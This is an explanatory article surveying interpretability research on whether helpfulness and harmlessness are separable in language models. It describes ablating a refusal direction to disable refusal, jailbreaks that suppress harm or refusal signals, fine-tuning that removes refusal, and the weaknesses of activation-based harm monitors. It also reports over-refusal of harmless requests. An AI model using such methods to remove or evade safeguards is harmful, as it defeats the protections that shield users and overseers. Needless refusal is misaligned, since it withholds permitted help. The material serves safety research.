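# Are helpfulness and harmlessness separable inside language models?

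## What helpfulness, harmlessness and separability mean inside a network

Companies train the language models behind chat assistants to be both helpful and harmless. Helpfulness is how well a response serves what the user asked for, and harmlessness is avoiding responses that would cause or assist harm. Both goals have to be met by one network with one set of internal numbers. Researchers can read and change those numbers to investigate whether the two goals depend on the same parts of the network or on different ones. The answer matters for building a safe model that is still useful, and for judging how easily someone could remove the model's safeguards.

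Helpfulness and harmlessness conflict on some requests. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, give the example of a user who wants technical details for setting off a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance. The material is common in fireworks, so the user may be preparing a display, doing a physics exercise or planning to hurt somebody. A full answer would help the user in all three cases, while a refusal would stop the one planning harm but fail the other two. Yuan and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, tested the company's o3 model with two wordings of the request that asked for the same information. o3 gave a full technical answer to the wording that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded slightly more suspicious.

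### Where the two terms come from

*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, by Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic (2021), proposed that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. In its description, a helpful assistant makes a clear and concise attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks, and steers ill-informed requests towards a better approach. A harmless assistant avoids offensive or discriminatory language, politely refuses to aid dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and ideally recognises disguised requests for such aid.

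These definitions overlap because the helpful assistant attempts a task only if the task isn't harmful. In an appendix, Askell and colleagues show that either term reduces to the other if being harmed is never in a person's interest and failing to serve a person's interest always counts as harming them. They kept both terms because active harm is easier in practice to tell from a withheld benefit. The reduction also works only when one person's interests are at stake. If someone wants a bomb to use on others, helping that person would harm the others. The distinction is therefore partly a convenience for measurement, and we shouldn't expect in advance that a network has a separate part for each term.

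In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers compare responses for helpfulness and harmlessness, without giving them strict definitions of either. In one set of conversations, workers asked for help and picked the more helpful of two responses, and in the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful response. The core dataset held about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. The researchers used these to train preference models, which are networks that predict which response people will favour. The preference models' scores then serve as the reward in training the assistant.

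A preference model trained only on helpfulness data or only on harmlessness data did much worse than chance on the other kind. Scoring below chance means that what it had learned led it to wrong answers, as would happen if it always ranked assistance above refusal. Training on both kinds largely fixed this, and larger models handled the mixture better. Giving harmlessness ten times the weight in training reduced accuracy on helpfulness by 7.4% in the smallest preference model (13 million parameters) but by only 1.5% in the largest (52 billion). Bai and colleagues suspected that the models first sorted requests into reasonable and harmful, then scored each group by its own standard, and that larger models sorted better. This is a guess about internal structure, but they measured only agreement with human preferences.

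Their early assistants also showed that training for harmlessness can make a model less helpful. Many of them recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the data, because a bare "I can't answer that" scores very well on harmlessness and is easy to learn. Workers had been picking the worse response, so the comparisons taught the model what to avoid but little about how to reply well to a harmful request. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) notes in a footnote that a model can be harmless simply by refusing to be helpful. Refusing a harmless request is now called over-refusal.

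On the 2022 data, a refusal usually counted as a loss of helpfulness. In later work, Yuan and colleagues count a response as helpful if it does the task directly, or if it declines clearly and offers a safe alternative. Their training reward multiplies a helpfulness score by a safety score, each between 0 and 1, so an unsafe answer gets no reward however useful it is, while a constructive refusal can get a high one. Comparing results across these years therefore requires checking which measure each one used.

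The alignment tax is the usefulness a model loses when developers make it safe. Bai and colleagues found a severe tax on benchmark scores in small models but a modest gain in their 13- and 52-billion-parameter models. The tax is presumably larger where safety and skill share internal features.

Tamper resistance is how much effort someone with a model's weights needs to undo a safeguard while keeping the model useful. A safeguard confined to one small part of the network is easy for that person to target.

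### Activations, weights and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta used in many of these experiments). Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it. This running vector is called the residual stream.

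Inside a layer, an attention component brings in information from earlier tokens. A second component consists of neurons, each of which computes one number from the incoming vector and writes to the stream in proportion to that number. The weights are the fixed numbers that training sets, about eight billion in this model, so changing them changes the model itself. Activations are the temporary numbers the model computes as it processes a given text, so changing them affects only that run.

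A property such as "this request is harmful" seldom has a dedicated neuron, so researchers look for a direction in activation space along which the property gets stronger. Networks appear to represent far more of these properties, or features, than they have dimensions, which is called superposition. A 4,096-dimensional space has at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular, so features overlap slightly. Removing one can therefore weaken many others a little.

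Three formulas do most of the work, and *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses all of them on refusal. To find a direction, take the activations $h(x)$ at one layer and token position for a set $R$ of prompts the model refuses and a set $N$ it answers, and subtract the averages:

$$v = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{x\in N} h(x)$$

This is the difference-in-means direction. It picks up whatever differs between the two sets, so if the refused prompts also happen to be ruder, it will contain some rudeness. Dividing $v$ by its length gives a unit direction $r$. To compare two directions, researchers use cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

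$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

To remove a unit direction from an activation, they subtract the part of the activation that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (r\cdot h)\,r$$

Ablation means removing a component to see what the model can no longer do, while steering means adding a multiple of $r$ to push its behaviour one way.

Removing a safety direction also weakens any useful direction that overlaps with it. Let the safety direction be $r = (1, 0)$ and a useful direction be $u = (0.6, 0.8)$, both of length 1, so their cosine is 0.6. Removing $r$ sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves $(0, 0.8)$, so $u$ keeps 0.8 of its length. In general, a direction whose cosine with $r$ is $c$ keeps $\sqrt{1-c^2}$ of its length, which is 100% at cosine 0, 99.5% at 0.1 and 44% at 0.9. A later layer that still reads along the original $u$ picks up only $u\cdot(0, 0.8) = 0.64$ of the original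 signal. Whether that harms the model's behaviour depends on how strong a signal the layer needs.

### Several functions under each name

"Harmlessness" covers at least three things a network might do. Refusal is declining a request. Harm recognition is the model's internal judgement that a request or text is harmful, whether or not it refuses. Harmful generation is the ability to produce usable harmful content when the model doesn't refuse. For the pyrotechnics request, a model might recognize the harm and answer anyway, and a weak model might refuse even though it couldn't have answered correctly.

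Steering experiments suggest that the link between recognizing harm and refusing varies from model to model. In *Knowing without Acting* (2026), researchers added a harm-recognition direction to the activations of three models as they processed ambiguous prompts. When Qwen2.5 and Mistral shifted to a harmful interpretation, they refused in more than 93% of cases. Llama 3.1 rarely refused; in 90.5% of cases it produced negative content with warnings attached. Recognition and refusal can also separate without such an intervention. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, reports that in a group of lower-resource languages, a classifier could still identify harmful requests from the activations even where attacks succeeded more often.

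Helpfulness also divides into willingness to comply and utility, which is general skill as measured by benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, code or instruction following. The two are easy to confuse in a results table. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) zeroed a small set of weights that supported harmful generation and found benchmark scores largely intact, with the biggest drop in instruction following. When they looked at the responses, they found that the edited model had become more cautious and refused too often, so at least part of the apparent loss of skill was reduced willingness to comply.

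Because so many functions are involved, a single scale from "safe" to "helpful" describes models badly. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) supports this with behavioural evidence alone. It tests models on matched versions of the same task with different apparent intent, and finds that some models fail to recognise that a request calls for limits, while others fail to keep to the limits when writing the answer.

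### Four tests of separability

Two functions are separable when someone can read, change or remove one with little effect on the other, and entangled when changing one changes the other. Researchers test this in four ways.

Two functions are *readable apart* when a probe, a small classifier trained on activations, can track one while picking up little about the other. For example, *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) reports two directions in a Qwen model, one for whether a text's moral reasoning argues from rules or from consequences and one for polarity. Positions along the first direction correlated at 0.90 with style of argument and 0.03 with polarity, while positions along the second correlated at 0.02 with style of argument and 0.86 with polarity.

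In 2022, Bai and colleagues tried to detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Without using any harmful examples, they measured how far a request's activations lay from those of ordinary helpfulness conversations. The best AUROC (also called AUC) was about 0.85, meaning that a random harmful request had about an 85% chance of scoring above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 0.5. Adding ten harmful examples raised the score to 0.94. The version without examples detects unusual requests as much as harmful ones, so it is weak evidence that the model recognizes harm itself.

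The method of measurement also matters. Of the four models in *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026), Gemma-3-4B gave the best probe on one dataset but the weakest separation along the difference-in-means direction. Its activations contained the information, but mostly not along the line between the two class averages.

Functions are *geometrically apart* when their directions have a cosine near zero. What counts as near depends on the number of dimensions, because two random vectors in $d$ dimensions typically have a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in magnitude, which is 0.016 for 4,096 dimensions and 0.00003 for a billion. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction from aligned weights back to pretrained weights, and found cosines of about 0.006 even where significant correlations existed.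 A cosine that small would be effectively zero in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream, but in a space of a billion weights it is about 200 times the chance level.

A low cosine can also come from noise, since two badly estimated directions will look unrelated even if the true directions are similar. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) controls for this. It compares a direction for harmful content with one for unsafe tool use, both forms of harm recognition, and finds that their cosine stays near zero through most layers. It then splits the data for each risk in half and estimates each direction twice. The two estimates agree at 0.81 in Qwen and 0.87 in Llama, so the directions are stable and noise doesn't explain the low cosine between them. Cosines also vary by layer. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harm-recognition and refusal directions in Llama-3.1-8B are closest around layer 12 and diverge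 most in layers 20 to 28, so a study's answer depends on which layers it measures.

Two functions are *removable apart* if ablating one leaves the other working. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), by Andy Arditi and colleagues, established this approach. The researchers removed one difference-in-means direction from the activations of chat models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, and the models then refused far fewer. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. Showing separability also requires measuring what else the intervention changed.

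Damage that abolishes refusal and spares arithmetic is not very strong evidence that the two are separable, because arithmetic may just be more robust, so that any damage would impair refusal first. Neuroscientists who study brain lesions therefore look for a double dissociation, in which one lesion impairs the first function and spares the second, and another lesion does the opposite. A difference in robustness can't explain both results. Orgad and colleagues report a double dissociation between refusal and harmful generation, in which impairing the weights behind either one left the other intact. *Rule vs. Consequence* uses the same term for its pair of readouts, but that is a weaker result because no function was impaired. Orgad and colleagues also argue that no single ablation can establish whether two functions are separable, so they remove more and more weights and plot the harm prevented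 against the utility lost. Harm and utility are separable by removal if harm falls steeply before utility changes, and entangled if they fall in proportion.

Functions are *trainable apart* when further training can change one without changing the other. In *Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Torr and colleagues (2024) found that a model trained on helpfulness data alone produced harmful content, and one trained on safety data alone failed to write a code snippet on request. A model trained on a naive mixture of the two datasets refused to write the code and still produced the harmful content. But when they used a training objective that ranks safe, helpful answers first and detailed harmful ones last, they raised harmlessness by 15% and preserved helpfulness. Whether two functions pass this test therefore depends on the data and the objective as well as on the network. In *Safety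 Alignment as Continual Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to make the functions trainable apart with orthogonal gradient projection, which keeps training updates at right angles to chosen directions and is meant to reduce the alignment tax.

### Why one test cannot stand in for another

In a hypothetical network, layer 10 represents harm recognition as a score along direction $a$, which is 1 for harmful requests and 0 for the rest. Layer 11 copies that score onto a perpendicular direction $b$, which controls refusal, and the model refuses whenever the value along $b$ exceeds 0.5.

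The cosine between $a$ and $b$ is exactly 0, so they are geometrically separate. On ordinary prompts, however, their values are always equal, so a probe on either predicts both and can't separate them. Ablating $b$ removes refusal but leaves recognition intact, while ablating $a$ before layer 11 removes both, because there is then nothing to copy from $a$ to $b$. Training can likewise remove the copying step without affecting recognition, but it can't erase recognition and keep this form of refusal.

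A behaviour can also pass the removal test even though its direction is not geometrically separate from the safety direction. The useful direction in the earlier example has a cosine of 0.6 with the safety direction, and removing the safety direction leaves a useful signal of 0.64. If later layers respond to any signal above 0.5, the behaviour is unaffected.

Real networks show the same mismatches. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes pairs of perpendicular refusal directions in which ablating either one changes how strongly the activations express the other. The paper proposes a stricter standard, representational independence, which two directions meet only if ablating either leaves the other's presence unchanged throughout the network. A lemma in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That* (2024) establishes that whether two directions are perpendicular gives no information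 about whether the quantities they read are statistically independent. For example, if activations are spread evenly over the surface of a unit sphere, readings along two perpendicular axes are uncorrelated, yet when one reading is close to 1 the other must be close to 0.

Different directions can also have nearly the same effect. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), steering along geometrically distinct refusal directions produced similar refusal rates and mainly changed how the refusal was phrased. Passing the removal test also doesn't make a removal permanent. After Orgad and colleagues pruned away most of their models' harmful generation, fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored it, although some of the recovered answers looked like harmful content but contained nothing usable.

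## Probing: what can be read from a model's activations

Probing is the usual way to test whether two functions can be read separately from a model's activations. Researchers have mostly probed for harm recognition and refusal, and they can distinguish the two in many chat models. It is less clear how much of the harm signal reflects only the wording of the request.

### How a linear probe works

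To build a linear probe for harm recognition, researchers collect harmful and harmless requests, run each one through the model, and save the activation vector $h$ from one layer at one token. Leaving the model itself unchanged, they then fit a vector of weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that the predicted probability of harm,

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h + b)}},$$

is close to 1 for the harmful requests and close to 0 for the rest. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and the prediction depends only on how far $h$ lies along it. A difference-in-means direction can do the same job with less fitting. Finally, the researchers score the probe on requests they kept out of the training data.

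A high score on held-out requests shows that the two groups of activations differ, but not why. The harmful requests usually come from one dataset and the harmless ones from another, so the groups also differ in vocabulary and phrasing. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) showed this problem in *False Sense of Security* with probes on Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 models. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out requests from familiar datasets, but they mostly missed harmful requests from new ones. One Llama-3.1-8B probe scored 99.5% on familiar data but caught only 29% of the requests in HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and the worst probes caught almost none.

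Wang and colleagues then ran controls to see what the probes had learned. A classifier that only counted words and short phrases, with no access to activations, usually scored above 95% on the familiar data. They also had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless without changing the sentence structure, turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread". A Llama-3.1-8B probe still flagged 79% of one rewritten dataset as harmful. When GPT-4o rephrased the same harmless content, the probe flagged only 4%, so it had relied heavily on the form of the request. Probes also flagged 40–80% of harmless questions that contained alarming words, such as one about killing a Python process.

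An untrained network can't recognise harm, so it is another useful control. In *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed difference-in-means directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 points in the training of OLMo 3 7B, an open model. Near initialisation, the directions already separated harmful from harmless prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9. Random weights still give different words different vectors, so a direction can separate prompts by their vocabulary. When a language model reworded the test prompts, early scores fell to about 0.6–0.8 for some categories but stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy. On Wang and colleagues' bomb-to-bread pairs, the untrained network scored near chance, and scores rose fairly steadily with training. That rise is better evidence that models learn to recognise harm than a near-perfect score on an ordinary test set.

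### Harm at one token, refusal at another

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked for harm recognition and refusal at different places in the prompt. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message to close it and open the model's reply. The researchers had noticed that models might stop refusing a request when these template tokens were missing, so they compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with activations at the last template token, in chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

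At the last instruction token and the last template token, Zhao and colleagues averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, of harmless requests that it answered. Harmfulness and refusal go together in both groups, so to tell them apart, they looked at the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests it answered and harmless requests it refused. At the last instruction token, the mistakes lay closer to the group that matched their content, so a harmful request that the model answered still resembled other harmful requests. At the last template token, the mistakes lay closer to the group that matched the model's behaviour.

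Subtracting one group's average activation from the other's gives a harmfulness direction at the instruction token and a refusal direction at the template token. The cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. But adding either direction to the activations for harmless requests made the models refuse, so refusal rates alone couldn't show whether the directions did different things.

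Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which recognising harm and refusing lead to opposite answers. After each instruction, they asked the model whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" meaning yes and "No" meaning no. For a request about making a cake, the model replied "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the reply to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, reversing the harmfulness direction changed the reply from "Certainly" to "No".

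The result for the harmfulness direction is convincing, because a push towards refusal wouldn't produce "Certainly". The result for the refusal direction is harder to interpret. Adding this direction to the bomb request turned "Certainly" into "No", so it seems to make negative words more likely whatever the question. The unchanged "No" for the cake request could mean that the model's judgement hadn't changed, or that the push towards "No" hid a change.

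Zhao and colleagues also measured both signals under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. The jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some of them. *HARC* reports a more mixed pattern for three jailbreaks on Llama-3.1-8B. A role-play prompt lowered the refusal signal but not the harm signal. Automated rewriting of the request lowered the harm signal but not the refusal signal, and disguising the request as code lowered both. So some jailbreaks work by keeping the model from recognising harm in the prompt.

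In those cases, *HARC* found that the harm signal came back over the first 32 tokens of the response, strongly for role-play and rewriting and moderately for code. However, *Bleeding Pathways* reports that activations for safe and harmful responses become harder to separate as generation goes on. Both findings can be true if the signal appears early in a response and then fades.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions. The models stopped refusing, but their internal harm signal barely changed, so training can alter refusal without removing a model's recognition of harm. The researchers also proposed a safeguard based on this signal, Latent Guard, which flags a request if the model's activations at the instruction token are closer to the average for harmful requests than to the average for harmless ones. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, Latent Guard was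 75% accurate, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier from Meta.

### A retest on fifteen models

*Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) retested these claims on 15 open chat models from four developers. It confirmed the split between the two positions but found the harm signal less useful than Latent Guard's first results suggested.

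They also repeated the missing-template experiment on 18 models and found that, without the template tokens, the models mostly became incoherent rather than more compliant. A search for stock refusal phrases counts an incoherent reply as acceptance. In Llama-3-8B, the number of harmful requests counted as accepted rose from 39 to 226. Zhao and colleagues had used runs like these to sort requests for the instruction-token analysis, so that analysis probably included requests wrongly counted as accepted.

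Mishra and colleagues' own test of the split avoids those runs. It uses requests on which two models disagree, with one refusing and the other answering. Let $\pi_{AB}$ be the AUROC with which model A's harm score predicts A's own refusals on those requests, and $\pi_{BA}$ the same for model B. If both scores were the same function of the text, one would be wrong wherever the other was right, because the two models made opposite decisions. The statistic

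$$\Pi_{AB} = \pi_{AB} + \pi_{BA} - 1$$

would then be zero. A positive value means that each model's score follows its own behaviour. For Latent Guard's score, the median was 0.04 at the instruction token and 0.23 at the last template token. For comparison, the model's own probability of opening its reply with a refusal gave 0.45. The signal at the template token therefore follows each model's decision, while the one at the instruction token mostly doesn't.

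They then checked whether the instruction-token signal contains anything beyond the text. They trained text-only classifiers on the same examples as the probes, then tested both on 2,248 requests, reworded so that harmful ones looked harmless and harmless ones looked harmful. One text classifier used weighted word counts (TF-IDF), and another used sentence embeddings, which are vectors that a small separate model computes to summarise a text. The table's last column gives the share of harmful requests each classifier caught when it flagged as many harmless requests as the chat model refused.

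| Classifier | Reads | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | activations | 0.65 | 24.1% |
| Linear probe | activations | 0.81 | 31.5% |
| Word counts | text | 0.75 | 23.9% |
| Sentence embeddings, linear | text | 0.79 | 32.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 | text | 0.81 | 39.5% |
| The model's own refusals | | | 32.1% |

The linear probe was about as good as the sentence-embedding classifier, and Latent Guard ranked requests worse than word counts did, although all the activation-based classifiers had scored at least 0.998 on familiar data. The probe was clearly better than the embedding classifier only on harmful requests with a legitimate-sounding justification, where its AUROC was 0.11 higher. The activations therefore contain some information about harm that the embeddings miss.

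When Mishra and colleagues moved Latent Guard to the template token, it caught more (44%), but there it was detecting the refusal decision. Much of the gain came from replies that hedged, or that refused in words the phrase search didn't cover. These results also make Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuning result less surprising. If the harm signal depends largely on the wording of the request, it should survive fine-tuning, which leaves the wording unchanged.

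### How the directions relate at different depths

*Knowing without Acting* predicts that harm recognition and refusal are linked in early layers and separate in deeper ones. It calls their directions the recognition axis and the execution axis. It estimates these axes by running Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B both normally and with the attention components most important for refusal switched off. The recognition axis is the difference in activations between harmful and harmless prompts with those components off. The execution axis is the components' effect on activations for harmful prompts, minus their effect for harmless ones. The cosine between the two axes was about −0.9 in early layers and approached the level of random vectors in deep layers.

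Other studies support the late separation. In *HARC*, the two directions also diverged most in late layers. Mishra and colleagues found that the template-token signal begins to follow a model's own refusals 40–50% of the way through the network. Before that, it is as independent of whether the model refuses as the signal at the instruction token is.

The early opposition is more doubtful because the method can produce it. Let $D$ be the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in a normal run, and $M$ the same difference with the refusal components turned off. The recognition axis then points roughly along $M$ and the execution axis along $D - M$. Subtracting $M$ makes the cosine between the axes negative whenever $M$ is longer than the part of $D$ that lies along $M$. The researchers also translated the axes into vocabulary, and the early and middle layers gave mostly formatting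 and code fragments, which doesn't look like harm recognition.

Even when the axes are nearly perpendicular, steering along one can still affect the other's function. Steering towards harm recognition made Qwen and Mistral refuse, but not Llama. Adding the execution axis to the models' activations on harmless requests from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions, raised refusals from zero to 96% in Llama, 42% in Mistral and 18% in Qwen. The three models have similar geometry but behave differently under steering.

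### How many directions harm takes up

Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025), in *Death by a Thousand Directions*, trained a separate probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B, including employment scams, weapons and racial hate. To see how many dimensions the 55 probe directions span, they computed the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{55}$ of the matrix of directions, from largest to smallest. The effective rank is the smallest $K$ for which

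$$\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_{k=1}^{55}\sigma_k^2} \ge 0.95.$$

It was 1 in every layer except the second-to-last, so the 55 probes pointed in almost the same direction.

One direction was enough to detect each kind of harm, but other directions carried the information too. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained a new probe, the new one was still highly accurate.

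The shared direction may also reflect something other than harm. Each probe had only 10 harmful training prompts, and the harmless prompts always came from Alpaca, so a rule like "unlike Alpaca" would have separated harmful from harmless prompts for all 55 probes. Average accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on new datasets. "Halifax" and "spokesman" were among the words that scored highest for harm.

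With 1,000 prompts per category, Maruyama and Pace found more structure in OLMo. Their seven directions were related but never merged into one. The directions for violence, drugs, financial crime and non-violent crime stayed close together throughout training, while the one for privacy stayed apart. Part of this arrangement was already there at initialisation, so vocabulary probably accounts for some of it.

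*Agent Safety From Within* has much tighter controls. It studies agents, which are models that act through software tools. It separates harmful content from unsafe tool use, such as making a payment when the user only asked the agent to check an invoice. To isolate tool use, the researchers took pairs of records with identical messages and final actions, and varied only the description of the tool the agent called. A direction in the activations of general-purpose models ranked the unsafe record above the safe one in up to 98% of pairs. When the researchers made the same edit to a tool the agent never called, the ranking fell to near chance. The direction therefore responds to how the action fits the tool, which couldn't be detected by checking for alarming words.

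The split-half check showed that noise doesn't explain the near-zero cosine between this direction and the one for harmful content. Each direction was also worse at ranking pairs of the other type. Harm recognition therefore has at least two parts in these models, and a probe for one can miss the other.

### Readable features that a model may not use

A probe detects information in the activations whether or not later layers use it. *Agent Safety From Within* also tested three guard models, which are classifiers that label content as safe or unsafe. Their answers ranked the tool-use pairs no better than chance, although a direction in their activations ranked up to 94% of the pairs correctly. A linear probe on Qwen3-4B, trained on data from six benchmarks, averaged 80.7 out of 100 on them (by macro-F1, a measure that weights both classes equally), compared with 62.3 for the best guard. When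 the researchers left each benchmark out of training in turn, the gap shrank, with scores of 62.6 and 61.1.

To tell whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and watch the model's behaviour. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) scores prompts along a harmfulness direction to see whether harm is readable, and adds or removes the same direction to see whether refusal changes. It attributes safety failures in languages with little training data to models not acting on harm they had represented. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) warns that a direction that separates two classes very well may still push behaviour the wrong way when added.

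Shah and colleagues' removal experiment suggests that Llama-3.1-8B relied little on their probe directions to recognise and refuse harmful requests. After they removed all 55 directions, the share of safe responses to harmful prompts rose from 89% to 91%, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, fell from 55% to 51%. They removed the directions at only five layers, so the model may have used similar information elsewhere.

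The final OLMo model refused about 31% of a mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Steering it by adding a harmfulness direction could raise that to nearly 100%, but subtracting the direction lowered refusals only modestly. Maruyama and Pace conclude that harm recognition is one of several inputs to refusal.

### Probes and helpfulness

All of these studies separate parts of harmlessness from each other, such as harm recognition from refusal, or one kind of harm from another. None probes for helpfulness, so they give only indirect evidence, mainly through over-refusal, on whether helpfulness and harmlessness are separable.

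Zhao and colleagues found that when a model refused harmless requests, its activations at the instruction token still looked like those for harmless requests. In an example from Mishra and colleagues, Qwen3-8B refused to "Create a 3-step plan to assassinate procrastination". Latent Guard flagged that request at the template token but not at the instruction token. If this were typical, developers could make models more helpful without making them less harmless by tying refusal more closely to the model's recognition of harm.

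The pattern isn't consistent across models, however. In 6 of the 15, the harm score at the instruction token was still higher for harmless requests the model refused than for ones it answered, even among requests that other models refused equally often. A probe trained on 2,000 examples per class looked promising on harmless requests with alarming words. With its threshold set to flag as many of those as the model refused, it caught 47 percentage points more harmful requests than the model's refusals did. But at the same threshold, it flagged 59% of harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping, while the models had refused only 4% of them. Using this probe to decide when to refuse would therefore introduce a different kind of over-refusal.

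## Removing the refusal direction and measuring what else is lost

A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, so researchers also remove parts of the model's activations to see what refusal depends on. The best-known experiments remove a single direction from a chat model's activations. The model then mostly stops refusing, while its scores on short benchmark questions hardly change. Scores fall more on benchmarks that need long reasoning, and the cause is still uncertain.

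### One direction in 13 models

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* covers 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, Andy Arditi and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from harmful and harmless instructions. They measured refusal by searching responses for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". Because a response can avoid those phrases without being harmful, they also used a classifier, Llama Guard 2, to judge whether each response was safe.

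Removing the refusal direction from Llama 3 8B cut its refusal rate on harmful requests from 95% to 1%, and the share of its responses that Llama Guard 2 judged safe from 97% to 15%. Adding the direction to Gemma 7B made the model decline to list three health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

A system prompt, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, can still make a model refuse after its refusal direction is removed. Llama 2 comes with a system prompt that includes an instruction to avoid harmful content. With that prompt, the edited Llama 2 7B gave harmful answers to 23% of requests, compared with 80% without it. The same prompt made almost no difference to the edited Qwen 7B.

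### Benchmark scores before and after

If refusal and general skill relied on the same direction, removing it should damage both. Arditi and colleagues therefore ran six utility benchmarks on every model before and after removing the direction. The table summarises the changes in percentage points.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Average change | Range | Models that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | knowledge | −0.5 | −2.0 to +0.2 | 9 of 13 |
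| ARC | school science | −0.3 | −1.1 to +0.7 | 9 of 13 |
| WinoGrande | working out what a word refers to | −0.3 | −1.3 to +0.7 | 8 of 13 |
| TinyHellaSwag | choosing a plausible continuation | 0.0 | −2.5 to +3.2 | 7 of 13 |
| GSM8K | arithmetic word problems | −0.8 | −6.3 to +1.5 | 10 of 13 |
| TruthfulQA | resisting common misconceptions | −3.2 | −5.9 to −1.0 | 13 of 13 |

Outside TruthfulQA, most of these changes are small enough to be noise. The main exception is Qwen 7B, which fell from 48.1% to 41.8% on GSM8K and lost two points on MMLU. Yi 34B had smaller but statistically significant losses on MMLU and WinoGrande. GSM8K scores fell in ten models, by less than two points in all but Qwen 7B, so removing the direction may slightly impair multi-step arithmetic.

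TruthfulQA scores fell in every model. Many of the benchmark's questions concern conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, and a good answer often disputes the question's premise. One question was why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships. The original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise. The edited model's answer included a statement that there was no definitive proof, followed by a list of reasons the government might have for secrecy. The edit may have left the model's factual knowledge intact but weakened its tendency to object. The drop would then partly reflect a change in refusal-like behaviour, but a user who wants accurate answers is still worse off.

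Arditi and colleagues concluded that removing the direction disables refusal with minimal effect on other capabilities. Refusal is therefore nearly separable, by the removal test, from the skills in the first five rows of the table. Geometry also gives a reason to expect this, because removal changes an activation only by its component along the direction, and that component is small for harmless requests.

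The way Arditi and colleagues chose the direction favours the same result. They had many candidates for each model and discarded those whose removal noticeably changed its behaviour on harmless prompts. The experiment therefore shows that each model has *some* direction that controls refusal and affects little else, and they call it an existence proof. Other parts of the refusal mechanism could still be entangled with general skill.

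### What a random direction does

A benchmark score might also hold steady because removing almost any single direction out of thousands does the model little harm. Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) controlled for this in *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* They removed the refusal direction and, separately, random directions from six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 32 billion parameters.

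Removing the refusal direction changed MMLU accuracy by 0.7 points or less in five models and lowered it by 2.1 points in Qwen3-32B. Removing a random direction changed it by at most 0.6 points in any model. Each score comes from 1,000 questions and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the drop in Qwen3-32B could be due to chance. In these models, removing the refusal direction affects MMLU accuracy little more than removing a random direction does.

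Stable MMLU scores after removing the refusal direction support separability, but MMLU can miss other losses. In Gemma-3-12B, Nguyen and colleagues couldn't find a refusal direction whose removal left behaviour on harmless prompts mostly unchanged. By their account, removing the one they used took out "substantial benign behavioral signal alongside refusal", yet the model's MMLU score went from 71.2% to 71.3%.

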